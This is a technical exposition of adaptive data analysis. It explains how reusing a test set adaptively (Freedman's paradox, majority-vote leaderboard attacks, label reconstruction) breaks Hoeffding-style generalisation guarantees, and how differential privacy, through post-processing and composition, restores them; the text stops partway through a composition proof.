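# Adaptive reuse of a dataset: how it breaks generalisation guarantees, and how stability that composes restores them

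## Samples, queries and the guarantee for questions fixed in advance

Adaptive data analysis means asking questions of a dataset when each question can depend on the answers to earlier ones. Researchers routinely do this, for example when they plot the data before choosing a model, or when they read a colleague's paper on a public dataset and then test a new idea on the same data. The usual statistical guarantees don't cover this practice, because they assume that each question was fixed before anyone saw the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) began the general study of what goes wrong and how to repair it. Its repair borrows from differential privacy, which limits how far one data point can shift the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. The guarantee that adaptivity threatens is much older and requires only a few definitions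 and one inequality.

### Populations, samples and queries

The population is an unknown probability distribution P over possible data points. A data point might be one person's record in a health survey, or a picture with its correct label in image recognition. The analyst wants to learn about P but has only a sample S of n data points drawn independently from P. S reflects both P and chance variation in which points were drawn.

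A statistical query is a function q that assigns every possible data point a number between 0 and 1. Its true answer, written q(P), is its average over the population. Its empirical average, q(S), is its average over the n points in the sample.

Test accuracy is a query of this kind. For a classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, q(x) is 1 if the classifier labels picture x correctly and 0 if it does not. Then q(S) is the share of the test pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and q(P) is its accuracy over the population of pictures. A different classifier gives a different query, so scoring a thousand classifiers on one test set means asking a thousand queries of one sample.

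Many other quantities fit the definition. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, mentions the prevalence of a disease and the average age of a population (with age rescaled to between 0 and 1). Dwork and colleagues add correlations between attributes. An analyst can also run a whole algorithm as a sequence of statistical queries if it uses the data only through averages. Sorrell (2025), in *Theory of Replicable ML*, lists gradient descent, principal component analysis and k-means clustering as examples.

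The notion comes from Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), which used it to study learning from examples when some of the labels are wrong. Kearns barred the learning algorithm from looking at individual examples. It could only submit a yes-or-no property of examples and an allowed error, and it received some number within that error of the property's true probability. This made the algorithm rely on statistical features of large samples rather than the oddities of single examples. Nearly every class of concepts that researchers could then learn efficiently from examples remained learnable under this restriction, with one notable exception, the parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even.

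Machine-learning textbooks often use "generalisation error" for a classifier's error rate on the population. In adaptive data analysis it usually means the gap between an answer and the true population value. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) defines the generalisation error of an answer a to a query q as |a − q(P)|. A poor classifier with an accurate test score has a high error rate but a small generalisation error in this second sense, which is the one that matters for reusing data.

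### The guarantee for one query and for many

In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding published the standard bound on how far q(S) is likely to stray from q(P) by chance. Weisstein's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for a sum of independent random variables, each confined to a known interval. The probability that the sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/D), where D is the total of the squared lengths of the intervals.

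To apply this to a query, let the random variables be q(x₁), …, q(xₙ), the values of q on the sample points. Each lies between 0 and 1, so D equals n. An error of α in the average is an error of nα in the sum, and putting t = nα turns the exponent into −2nα². Errors can go in either direction, which doubles the bound:

Pr( |q(S) − q(P)| ≥ α ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nα²)

The right-hand side does not depend on P, so the same numbers hold for easy and hard populations and for good and bad classifiers.

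If δ is the acceptable probability of failure, setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for α gives an error of at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With n = 10,000 test points and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The bound is somewhat loose because it covers every population. For a classifier that is right half the time, which is the worst case, the normal approximation gives about one percentage point.

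For several queries at once, the extra ingredient is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The events may be related in any way whatever. If an analyst fixes k queries in advance, each empirical average is off by α or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nα²), so the probability that any of them is off by that much is at most 2k·exp(−2nα²). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for n gives

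n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2α²)

For a fixed level of confidence, then, about log(k)/α² data points suffice for k queries. The number of queries enters only through its logarithm.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 test points and 1,001 classifiers, all finished before anyone opens the test set. For 95% confidence, 2k/δ is 40,040, and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023. With 95% confidence, every one of the 1,001 test accuracies is therefore within about 2.3 percentage points of the corresponding population accuracy. The margin for a single classifier is 1.4 points, so testing about a thousand times as many less than doubles it. A million classifiers would need a margin of 3.0 points, and a margin of 5 points would allow more than 10²⁰ classifiers on the same test set. Narrowing the margin takes far more data than adding classifiers does,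 since halving α requires four times as many test points.

The laboratory may also rank the classifiers, pick the winner and publish its score. The bound still covers that score, even though the laboratory chose the winner after seeing the results, because it holds for all 1,001 scores simultaneously. Statisticians call the underlying issue the multiple comparisons problem and have good tools for it, such as controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of reported findings that are false). Those tools, too, generally apply to a set of tests that the analyst chose beforehand.

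The derivation assumes that the sample points are independent of one another and that the query is independent of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality needs the values q(x₁), …, q(xₙ) to be independent, and the argument also needs each value to have expectation q(P). If q is fixed before the sample is drawn, both conditions follow from drawing the points independently from P. If someone uses the sample to choose q, then x₁ affects q(x₁) both as the point being evaluated and through the choice of q. Nikolov and Lucas (2018) point out in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP* that the terms of the sum may then no longer be independent, and the empirical average may no longer be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The union bound still holds, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer bounds the k probabilities being summed.

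The requirement that queries be fixed in advance is well known. Lecture slides from ISTA, a research institute in Austria, include it when they define test error as an unbiased estimate, and say only that "things might go wrong" otherwise. One classical type of guarantee holds however the analyst chooses queries, as long as they come from a given class of limited complexity, because it bounds the error uniformly over the whole class. Complexity can be measured, for instance, by VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

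### The analyst and the mechanism

Theorists model queries that depend on earlier answers as a game between two parties. The mechanism is an algorithm that holds the sample. The analyst asks the questions, and may be a person, a program or an entire research community. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules. First, the mechanism receives n points drawn independently from P. Then, in each round j from 1 to k, the analyst submits a statistical query qⱼ, which may depend on all the earlier queries and answers, and the mechanism replies with a number aⱼ. The transcript is the full record of queries and answers.

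The analyst learns about the sample only through the answers. In Smith's version of the game, too, this is the only restriction on how the analyst picks queries. The mechanism succeeds if the largest of the k errors |aⱼ − qⱼ(P)| stays below a chosen tolerance, so a single bad answer counts as a failure. It must succeed with high probability (Cohen and colleagues ask for at least 9/10) for every population and every analyst, including one trying to make it fail.

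The guarantee must hold even against a hostile analyst because nobody can write down in advance how a scientist will react to every possible plot or score, and a guarantee against all analysts needs no such description. Real analysts seldom want their own results to be wrong, so a mechanism that fails this demanding standard may still serve a cooperative analyst well.

The simplest mechanism answers each query with its empirical average, as a plain test set does. If the analyst fixes all k queries beforehand, the inequality above applies and this mechanism does well. In the terminology of Liu and colleagues, such an analyst is non-adaptive and uses one round of adaptivity, where a round is a batch of queries fixed before any of them is answered. A fully adaptive analyst chooses each query after seeing all previous answers, and so uses k rounds. Much ordinary work falls in between. The number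 of rounds measures the length of the chain of dependence, and it can be small even when there are many queries.

Feature selection is an example of a short chain. Liu and colleagues describe an analysis that computes the correlation between a label and each of 400 attributes, then builds a classifier from those correlations and evaluates it on the same data. This takes 401 queries but only two rounds, because the first 400 do not depend on each other. Screening variables and then running a regression on the selected ones follows the same pattern.

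Hyperparameter tuning usually makes a longer chain of queries. Hyperparameters are the settings an engineer chooses outside the training process, such as the size of a model or how fast it learns. The engineer trains a model, checks its score on data set aside for this, changes a setting and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. Each score influences the next model, and each model is a new query to the same data.

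The game describes competition leaderboards almost literally. Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis contests, gives entrants training data and keeps a test set to itself. As Dwork and colleagues describe it, an entrant submits a model, receives its score on the test set and may then submit another. The organisers are the mechanism, and the entrants together are the analyst because they can see each other's scores on a public leaderboard. As a precaution, Kaggle evaluates the best entries at the end on a second, previously unused test set.

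Adaptive reuse is hardest to notice when it is spread across several studies of one public dataset. A team may write down its hypothesis and whole analysis plan before opening the files, as textbooks advise, but if the hypothesis came from an earlier paper on the same dataset, the plan still depends on the sample. The teams have then reused the data adaptively as a group, even though no single team did anything adaptive.

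### Fresh data for every question

The traditional defence is to test a finding on data that played no part in producing it. Fresh data are often expensive or impossible to get, so analysts split what they have into a training set, used to develop the classifier, and a holdout set, used to check it. Machine-learning benchmarks rely on the same split. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the practice as "anything goes" on the training set, with the test set used to rank the models. The check is valid the first time the holdout set is used. The training points are independent of the holdout points, so the classifier is a fixed query relative to the holdout set, however heavily it depends on the training points.

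Setting data aside postpones the problem by one round, because once an analyst has seen a holdout score and changed the classifier in response, the new classifier depends on the holdout set. Smith points out that any further hypothesis tested on that set has the same defect.

In sample splitting, the analyst divides the sample into k separate parts and uses each part for only one query. The query qⱼ in round j may depend on everything the analyst learned from parts 1 to j − 1, but part j is independent of all of them. Given the earlier rounds, qⱼ is a fixed function and part j is a fresh sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to that part as it does for queries fixed in advance. The union bound then combines the k rounds, and the resulting guarantee holds under any amount of adaptivity.

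Splitting the data this way requires much more of it, because each part must by itself be large enough for the desired accuracy. The total comes to k·ln(2k/δ)/(2α²), which is k times the requirement for queries fixed in advance. If the laboratory with 10,000 test points divided them among its 1,001 classifiers, each classifier would get nine points, and the margin that covers all the scores at 95% confidence would be 77 percentage points, which is useless. To get back to 2.3 points, the laboratory would need about ten million test points instead of ten thousand.

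The analyst must also split the data before asking the first question, which means knowing k, or at least an upper bound on it, to decide how large the parts should be. Smith notes that everyone who uses a public dataset would have to agree on the partition, including research groups that have never been in contact and those that start using the data years later.

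## How a few adaptive questions defeat the guarantee

Sample splitting uses up so much data that analysts usually answer their next question with data they have already seen. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman used random numbers and two regressions to show how badly this can mislead them.

### Freedman's paradox

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the kind of analysis Freedman had in mind. A researcher wants to explain blood pressure using hundreds of dietary variables. They pick the variables that look promising, fit a linear regression to those alone, and report the result of a textbook significance test.

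Freedman tried this on a table of independent random numbers with 100 rows and 51 columns, so no column had any real relationship to another. He took one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanatory variables. He ran a regression on all 50, kept the variables that were significant at the lenient 25% level, and fitted a second regression to the same rows using only those.

Freedman repeated the exercise ten times. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it 1,000 times. In the first regression, R², the share of the outcome's variation that the variables account for, averaged 0.50, because 50 coefficients fitted to 100 rows will absorb about half of any noise. The F-statistic allows for this by dividing the variation explained per variable by the variation left over per spare row, which gives about 1 when there is no relationship. It averaged 1.05, with an average p-value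 of 0.50, so the first regression correctly showed no relationship. In the second regression, the F-statistic averaged 3.28 and the p-value 0.011, well below the usual 5% threshold.

The false signal comes from the screening. A 25% threshold keeps about 12.5 of the 50 noise variables. That many variables chosen in advance would have explained about 12.5% of the variation. The selected ones explained 31%, because screening keeps the variables that happen to fit the outcome best in these rows. The second F-statistic is then roughly (0.31/12.5) ÷ (0.69/87.5), or 3.1. The formula includes only the number of variables in the second regression, so it doesn't correct for the 37 or so that the analyst discarded.

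Confidence intervals fail as well. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran a smaller version with 40 rows and 20 noise variables. They used stepwise selection, a common procedure that adds and removes variables according to their p-values, with a threshold of 15%. The nominal 95% intervals for the surviving variables contained the true value, zero, only 42% of the time. With a 5% threshold they would never contain it, because a variable would survive only if its 95% interval excluded zero. Selection also biases estimates of real effects. When Lukacs and colleagues gave one variable a weak true coefficient of 0.05, its average estimate after stepwise selection was 0.168, because the procedure mostly kept the variable in samples that exaggerated its effect.

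Resampling the same data does not reliably solve the problem. Freedman, Navidi and Peters (1988), in *On the Impact of Variable Selection in Fitting Regression Equations*, warn that the bootstrap and the jackknife may not help when there are many variables. Both are standard ways of estimating error by recomputing a result on altered copies of the sample.

Statisticians usually discuss this as a problem of variable selection. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) treat it as an early demonstration of adaptive reuse and model their test of a reusable holdout set on it.

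Freedman had only two rows of data per variable. A larger sample reduces the problem, but slowly, as an example in the appendix to the first paper by Dwork and colleagues shows. The data are n points with d attributes, all independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst asks for the sample average of each attribute and notes only whether it is positive or negative. The analyst then multiplies each attribute by the sign of its average, adds the results, and divides by √d so that the combined score also has standard deviation 1.

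The combined score's true average is zero. On the sample, every attribute contributes a positive amount, about √(2/(πn)) on average, because the analyst chose its sign using the same data. Adding the d contributions and dividing by √d gives √(2d/(πn)), which is about 0.25 with 10,000 points and 1,000 attributes. If the analyst had fixed the signs beforehand, the attributes' small chance errors would mostly have cancelled, and the sample average would typically have differed from zero by about 0.01.

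### A majority vote on random labels

The same trick works on a test set. Take the laboratory with 10,000 test points, and suppose that each label is the result of a fair coin toss with no connection to the picture. Every classifier then has a population accuracy of exactly 50%. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k random classifiers. Each one assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every possible picture.
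2. Look at the k scores. Wherever a score is below 50%, flip all of that classifier's labels, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%.
3. Build a final classifier that gives each picture the label favoured by the majority of the k classifiers, after flipping.

To find the final classifier's score, start with a single random one. The number of test points it gets right behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses, so its score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point here. The average distance from 50%, in either direction, is √(2/π) times that, which comes to 1/√(2πn), or 0.4 points. After the flipping, all the scores lie on the upper side. On any given test point, then, each classifier is right with probability

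1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

which is 50.4%.

Now count the correct votes on one test point. The k votes are independent of one another, because the analyst drew the classifiers independently and flipped each according to its own score alone. With k = 1,000, the expected number of correct votes is 504, which is 4 more than half, and the standard deviation is √k/2, or about 16. The majority is right if the count exceeds 500. In general the expected surplus over half is k/√(2πn). Dividing that by √k/2 gives √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations, the same expression as in the noise example with k in place of d. The normal approximation therefore gives

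measured accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2k/(πn))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 the expression under the root is 0.0637, its root is 0.252, and Φ(0.252) is 0.600. The final classifier scores about 60% on the test set. On new pictures it is still tossing a coin.

The laboratory has scored 1,001 classifiers, the number for which the earlier bound gave a margin of 2.3 points. The table compares the bound's margin with the result of the attack for three values of k, all on 10,000 test points.

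| Random classifiers (k) | 95% margin if all k + 1 classifiers were fixed in advance | Expected score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 78.8% | 50% |

The margin for fixed classifiers barely changes as k grows. But while k is small compared with n, the attack's excess over 50% is close to (1/π)·√(k/n), so it doubles when the number of queries quadruples. With about fifty random classifiers, the vote is already more than 2.3 points above 50%.

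*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), which also proposes a more robust leaderboard algorithm, describes a slightly weaker version of the attack. The attacker discards submissions that score below 50% instead of flipping them, which wastes half of the queries and would lower the 60% to about 57%. Blum and Hardt tested this attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which set the public leaderboard. As the number of queries grew, the final submission's public score improved steadily, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

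Rounding the scores does little to stop this. Blum and Hardt prove that the bias remains of order √(k/n) even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to matter for any test set of realistic size.

The last step resembles ordinary practice, even though nobody submits random labels in earnest. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) analyse a stronger version in which the weight of each classifier's vote depends on its score, and point out that the result is close to what boosting and other common ways of combining models produce. An engineer who keeps the models that did well on the test set and averages them is unintentionally doing much the same thing.

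### Where the guarantee breaks

The first 1,000 scores are sound because the analyst chose those classifiers without knowing the labels, so only the final query gives a misleading score.

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, for any one classifier fixed before the sample is drawn, the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy with high probability over the draw of the sample. The majority vote would need a much stronger guarantee that, with high probability over the draw, the measured accuracy is close to the true accuracy for all classifiers at once.

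With random labels, the stronger statement is false for every sample. Whatever the 10,000 labels are, some classifier assigns exactly those labels, so it scores 100% on the sample although its true accuracy is 50%. This is consistent with Hoeffding, because if the analyst names that classifier in advance, the chance of drawing a sample that matches it is one in 2^10,000. Each classifier is misleading on only a tiny fraction of samples, but together those fractions cover every possible sample. An analyst who knows nothing about the labels has almost no chance of picking a classifier that misleads on the sample at hand, but the scores reveal information about the labels, roughly one useful bit at a time.

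The paper on holdout reuse extends the point from single queries to whole analyses. A step that is reliable for any fixed values of the earlier results may be unreliable for the actual values, because they came from the same sample.

The attack needs only one adaptive decision. The analyst could submit all 1,000 random classifiers at once, because none of them depends on another's score. Only the majority vote depends on earlier answers. The attack takes two rounds if a non-adaptive analysis counts as one. (Dwork and colleagues do not count the first batch, so they call this a single round of adaptivity.) Forbidding long chains of dependent queries would therefore not protect a mechanism that returns exact averages.

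### The price of exact averages

The attack also shows how large a sample must be for exact averages to stay accurate. Setting its excess, (1/π)·√(k/n), equal to a tolerated error α and solving for n gives

n ≈ k/(π²α²).

With fewer test points than this, the attack pushes the error above α. To estimate the accuracy of the majority vote of 1,000 random classifiers to within 2.3 percentage points, the laboratory would need about 190,000 test points, compared with the 10,000 that were enough for classifiers fixed in advance.

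According to *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015), answering k fixed queries with exact averages takes about log(k)/α² points, while answering k adaptive ones takes exponentially more, about k/α². Feldman and colleagues cite √(k/n) as the order of the worst possible bias on a two-label test set, so apart from logarithmic factors, no attack can do much better than the majority vote. Sample splitting also needs a number of points proportional to k, so in the worst case an analyst who reuses the whole sample and reads off exact averages gains little over one who uses a fresh part of the data for every question.

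An older result from privacy research leads to the same conclusion. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database that holds one secret bit per person and answers questions about totals over groups of people. They showed that someone who asks enough such questions can work out nearly all of the bits. Test labels are also secret bits, and a test score is a total divided by n, so someone who asks for enough test scores can work out nearly all of the labels.

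If the scores are exact and the analyst can see the test pictures, as Kaggle entrants often can, reconstructing the labels is easy. The analyst submits a list that labels every picture 1, then changes one label at a time. The score goes up by 1/n if the change was right and down by 1/n if it was wrong, so n + 1 submissions reveal every label. Feldman and colleagues cite a result of Erdős and Rényi that the best strategy needs only on the order of n/log n submissions. It could hardly need fewer, because one score on 10,000 pictures has only 10,001 possible values and so carries at most 13.3 bits. Determining 10,000 labels therefore takes at least 753 scores.

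Random submissions also work when the reported scores are slightly wrong. Suppose a candidate list of labels differs from the true list in m places. On a random submission, the scores computed from the two lists will typically differ by about √m/n. If m is a fixed fraction of n, say a tenth, this difference is a fixed multiple of 1/√n. So if the errors in the reported scores are smaller than a suitable multiple of 1/√n, each random submission has a fair chance of ruling out a bad candidate. There are 2ⁿ candidates, and the union bound shows that some constant times n submissions will, with high probability, rule out every candidate with more than a tenth of its labels wrong.

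An analyst who has reconstructed the labels can then submit a classifier that looks them up. It scores close to 100%, although its true accuracy is 50%. Here too, the look-up classifier is the only adaptive query. Bassily and colleagues use the same idea on a smaller scale to show that, after on the order of α²n random queries, an analyst can find a query whose empirical average is wrong by α.

A mechanism that gives too many answers that are too exact therefore exposes individual records and also makes later answers inaccurate. Defences against reconstruction led to differential privacy, as Feldman and colleagues recount, and so a tool for protecting personal data became useful in statistics. Adding noise still doesn't allow unlimited queries, because other attacks defeat every computationally efficient mechanism once the queries greatly outnumber n².

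### Counting the tests that nobody ran

Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix the problem. The laboratory scored 1,001 classifiers, so it could apply the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of scoring at least 10 points away from the truth at 2·exp(−200), or about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷. Multiplying by 1,001 raises this to only about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴, so the corrected test would still declare a coin-tossing classifier better than chance with near certainty.

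The correction fails because it counts only the 1,001 classifiers that the analyst submitted, when it should also count those the analyst would have submitted if the labels had been different. Once the 1,000 random classifiers are drawn, the final vote depends on which of them need flipping, and there are 2^1,000 possible patterns of flips. The vote that each pattern leads to is a fixed function before anyone sees a score, so the union bound can cover all of these votes. Replacing 1,001 with 2^1,000 in the earlier formula gives a margin of 18.7 points, and the attack's 10 points fall inside it. Likewise, the second regression in Freedman's simulation was one of 2^50 that the screening could have led to.

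Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken made this point about empirical science under the name "garden of forking paths", and Hardt illustrates it with Freedman's paradox. Suppose a psychologist expects a treatment to improve memory, sees in the data that the difference is concentrated among older participants, and tests for an effect in that group. The psychologist has run only one test and hidden nothing. But with other data the difference might have appeared among women, or only in the second week, and the psychologist would have tested that instead. The p-value does not account for these other possible tests. Gelman and Loken stress that the problem can arise even when the researcher isn't fishing for significant results and stated the general hypothesis ahead of time.

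For the majority vote, the possible paths are easy to count because the analyst follows a three-step recipe. When the analyst is a person, Dwork and colleagues consider such a count technically difficult and often impractical, since it has to include everything the person might have done in response to every result that might have come up. Statisticians have also developed procedures that control false discoveries when tests arrive one by one, but these require each test to keep its statistical properties given the outcomes of the previous ones, a condition that fails when data is reused adaptively.

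Pre-registration removes the problem by having researchers commit to a full analysis plan before they see the data, which leaves only one possible analysis. Hardt accepts that this works in simple cases but finds it too restrictive in general, because much of modern data analysis consists of looking at results and deciding what to try next.

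## Which kinds of stability survive a chain of adaptive steps

Exact averages fail under reuse because they reveal too much about individual data points. A mechanism could instead limit how much any one point affects its answers. Learning theorists have studied such limits since the 1970s under the name of stability, and have shown that a stable learning algorithm does about as well on new data as on its training data. Their definitions suit an algorithm that runs once, but no longer ensure this when someone uses the output to decide what to compute next.

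### Stability for a single algorithm

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) sets out the classical definitions. A learning algorithm takes n training points and returns a function, such as a rule for predicting house prices. The function's loss at a data point, here between 0 and 1, measures how badly it does there. The algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one point from any training set changes the loss at every possible data point by at most β. Replacing a point means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

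Weaker versions include hypothesis stability, which limits the average change over random training sets and data points, and error stability, which limits only the change in the function's expected loss.

If one training point has little influence on the output, the output can't fit that point much better than it fits a new one. From this idea Bousquet and Elisseeff derive a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set:

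population loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + 1)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 training points and β = 1/(2n), we can be 95% confident that the population loss exceeds the training loss by at most 0.037. That is about three times the margin for a function chosen before anyone saw the data. The bound becomes uninformative once β reaches about 1/√n, which *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) describes as common.

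Many standard methods are stable enough. Regularised regression minimises the training loss plus λ times a penalty on complicated functions, and its β is proportional to 1/(λn). The bound does not depend on the size of the class of functions that the algorithm searches, so stability arguments also work for the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a point by a vote among the k closest training points. Its class has infinite VC dimension, so bounds based on complexity give no guarantee, but its hypothesis stability is of order √k/n. Algorithms that only minimise the training error are usually not stable in this sense.

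### A stable answer that gives away the sample

An exact average is also very stable, since replacing one of the n sample points changes the average of any statistical query by at most 1/n. Even so, the majority vote raised the apparent accuracy of a coin-tossing classifier to 60%, and in a more artificial example a single answer makes generalisation fail far more severely.

If the possible data points are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and q assigns the value (n + 1)^(−j) to point j, then n times the empirical average is the sum of these values over the sample. Each possible point occurs between 0 and n times, so its count fits into one digit in base n + 1. The j-th digit of the sum after the radix point is therefore the number of times point j occurs in the sample.

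With nine sample points, the base is 10. Suppose that points 1 to 7 occur 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 1 and 2 times. The empirical average is 0.0223668. The analyst multiplies it by nine to get 0.2013012 and reads the seven counts from the digits after the decimal point. If someone replaces one copy of point 4 with a copy of point 5, the average changes by only 0.00001, to 0.0223568, but the analyst still recovers the new counts exactly, as 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

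The analyst can then ask a second query that is 1 on every point in the sample and 0 everywhere else. Its empirical average is 1, but its true average is close to 0 if the population is spread over far more than n possible points.

Together, the two steps form one algorithm that takes the sample and outputs the second query. Removing a point that occurs only once changes the value of that query at that point from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. The combined algorithm is therefore as unstable as possible, even though its first step was extremely stable and its second step did not access the data.

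Smith describes an example of this kind and concedes that it looks contrived. It needs an answer with many exact digits, and it seems impossible with queries that take only the values 0 and 1. The majority vote works with ordinary queries and without many digits, but it needs more queries.

Even a single classifier can lose stability when it converts a score to a label. Many classifiers use the sign of a numerical score as the label. Changing one training point may move a stable algorithm's score for some input from 0.001 to −0.001, which flips the label. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a classifier's uniform stability for right-or-wrong loss can only be 0 or 1, so they analyse the scores instead.

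Stability that is useful under reuse must therefore have two further properties:

- **Closure under post-processing.** If an algorithm is stable, any further computation on its output that does not touch the data again must be equally stable.
- **Adaptive composition.** If an analyst runs several stable algorithms on the same data and chooses each one after seeing the earlier outputs, the whole sequence must still be stable, perhaps with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

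As Dwork and colleagues point out, the classical notions have neither.

### Stability of the output distribution

Stability that only requires outputs to be numerically close does not survive a chain of adaptive steps, because the analyst can react to 0.0223668 in one way and to 0.0223568 in a completely different way. Every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the data has this problem. If changing one data point changes the output at all, a later step can map one output to 0 and the other to 1.

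A randomised algorithm can do better, because both samples can lead to the same outputs with nearly the same probabilities. Whatever the analyst does in response to an output is then nearly as likely under either sample. Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one point and every set R of possible outputs,

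Pr[M(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ R] + δ

Here δ is part of the definition of stability, not the failure probability in the bounds above. The probabilities are only over the algorithm's random choices. The condition holds for every pair of samples, including very unlikely ones, so it requires no assumption about the population. It also holds with S and S′ exchanged.

For small ε, the factor e^ε is about 1 + ε. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event that has probability 10% on one sample has probability between 9.05% and 11.05% after someone replaces one point in the sample. The case δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy.

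A positive δ allows rare failures, which may be severe. For example, an algorithm that publishes the entire sample with probability δ and otherwise outputs nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. This is why δ is typically tiny, such as one in a million, while ε can be much larger.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't require the data to be about people. Bassily and colleagues call it max-KL stability, to emphasise its relation to other notions of algorithmic stability. It also implies a version of classical stability. Dwork and colleagues show that if an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm outputs a function with values between 0 and 1, replacing one sample point changes the function's expected value at any data point by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

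Other ways of comparing the two output distributions give weaker kinds of stability. Total-variation (TV) stability limits the plain difference in probability. An algorithm is ε-TV stable if |Pr[M(S) ∈ R] − Pr[M(S′) ∈ R]| is at most ε for every set R. KL stability uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

average over outputs r of M(S) of ln( Pr[M(S) = r] / Pr[M(S′) = r] ) ≤ 2ε²

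Bassily and colleagues show that, for ε up to 1, pure ε-differential privacy implies ε-KL stability, which implies ε-TV stability. All three are closed under post-processing and compose adaptively, though at different rates. Over k steps, the TV parameter can grow to kε. The KL parameter grows only to ε√k, because ε-KL stability bounds the KL divergence of each step by 2ε², and these divergences add up to at most 2kε² = 2(ε√k)².

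TV stability allows an algorithm to reveal sample points exactly. For example, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen sample point is (1/n)-TV stable, because replacing a point matters only if the algorithm picks it. After n runs, the analyst will have seen about 63% of the sample. KL stability rules this algorithm out, because some outputs are possible on S but impossible on S′, which makes the divergence infinite. The weaker notions also give weaker generalisation bounds. Other measures of dependence on the data, such as max-information, also compose.

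### Achieving the definition with Laplace noise

The standard way to answer a numerical query with differential privacy is to add random noise to the exact answer. The Laplace mechanism uses noise with density

(1/(2b))·exp(−|y|/b)

which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale b is the sensitivity of the quantity divided by ε. For the empirical average of a statistical query the sensitivity is 1/n, so b = 1/(nε).

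To check that this works, take any possible answer a. Its density on sample S is proportional to exp(−nε·|a − q(S)|), and on S′ it is proportional to exp(−nε·|a − q(S′)|). The ratio of the two densities is

exp( nε·( |a − q(S′)| − |a − q(S)| ) )

The distances from a to q(S) and to q(S′) differ by at most |q(S) − q(S′)|, which is at most 1/n. The ratio is therefore at most e^ε for every a, and integrating the densities over any set R of answers shows that the definition holds with δ = 0.

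The kind of stability depends on the shape of the noise. Noise spread evenly over a fixed interval makes some answers possible on S and impossible on S′, so it gives only TV stability. Normally distributed noise works if δ is positive, because the ratio exceeds e^ε only for answers far in the tails.

With 10,000 sample points and ε = 0.1, the noise has a scale of 0.1 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Random sampling can already give a test score a standard deviation of up to half a point, so the noise adds little error to a single answer. But it is enough to defeat the query that encoded the sample in its digits, because the exact answer to that query always lies between 0 and 1/(n + 1), and the noise scale is larger than this range for any ε up to 1.

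### Why post-processing and composition hold

Post-processing the output of a differentially private algorithm preserves its privacy guarantee, and the proof is short. Suppose M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is a function applied to its output. The result f(M(S)) falls in a set T exactly when M(S) falls in the set of outputs that f sends into T. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs, including that one, so the inequality holds for f(M(S)) with the same ε and δ. If f uses random choices of its own, we can treat them as made beforehand. The inequality holds for each way they could turn out, and therefore also on average.

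For composition, suppose the analyst runs k algorithms on the same sample S, where the j-th satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter εⱼ whatever the earlier outputs were. The probability of obtaining a given list of outputs a₁, …, aₖ from S is a product of k factors. The j-th factor is the probability that the j-th algorithm outputs aⱼ, given that the earlier outputs were a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁. The probability of obtaining the same list from S′ is a product of the same form.

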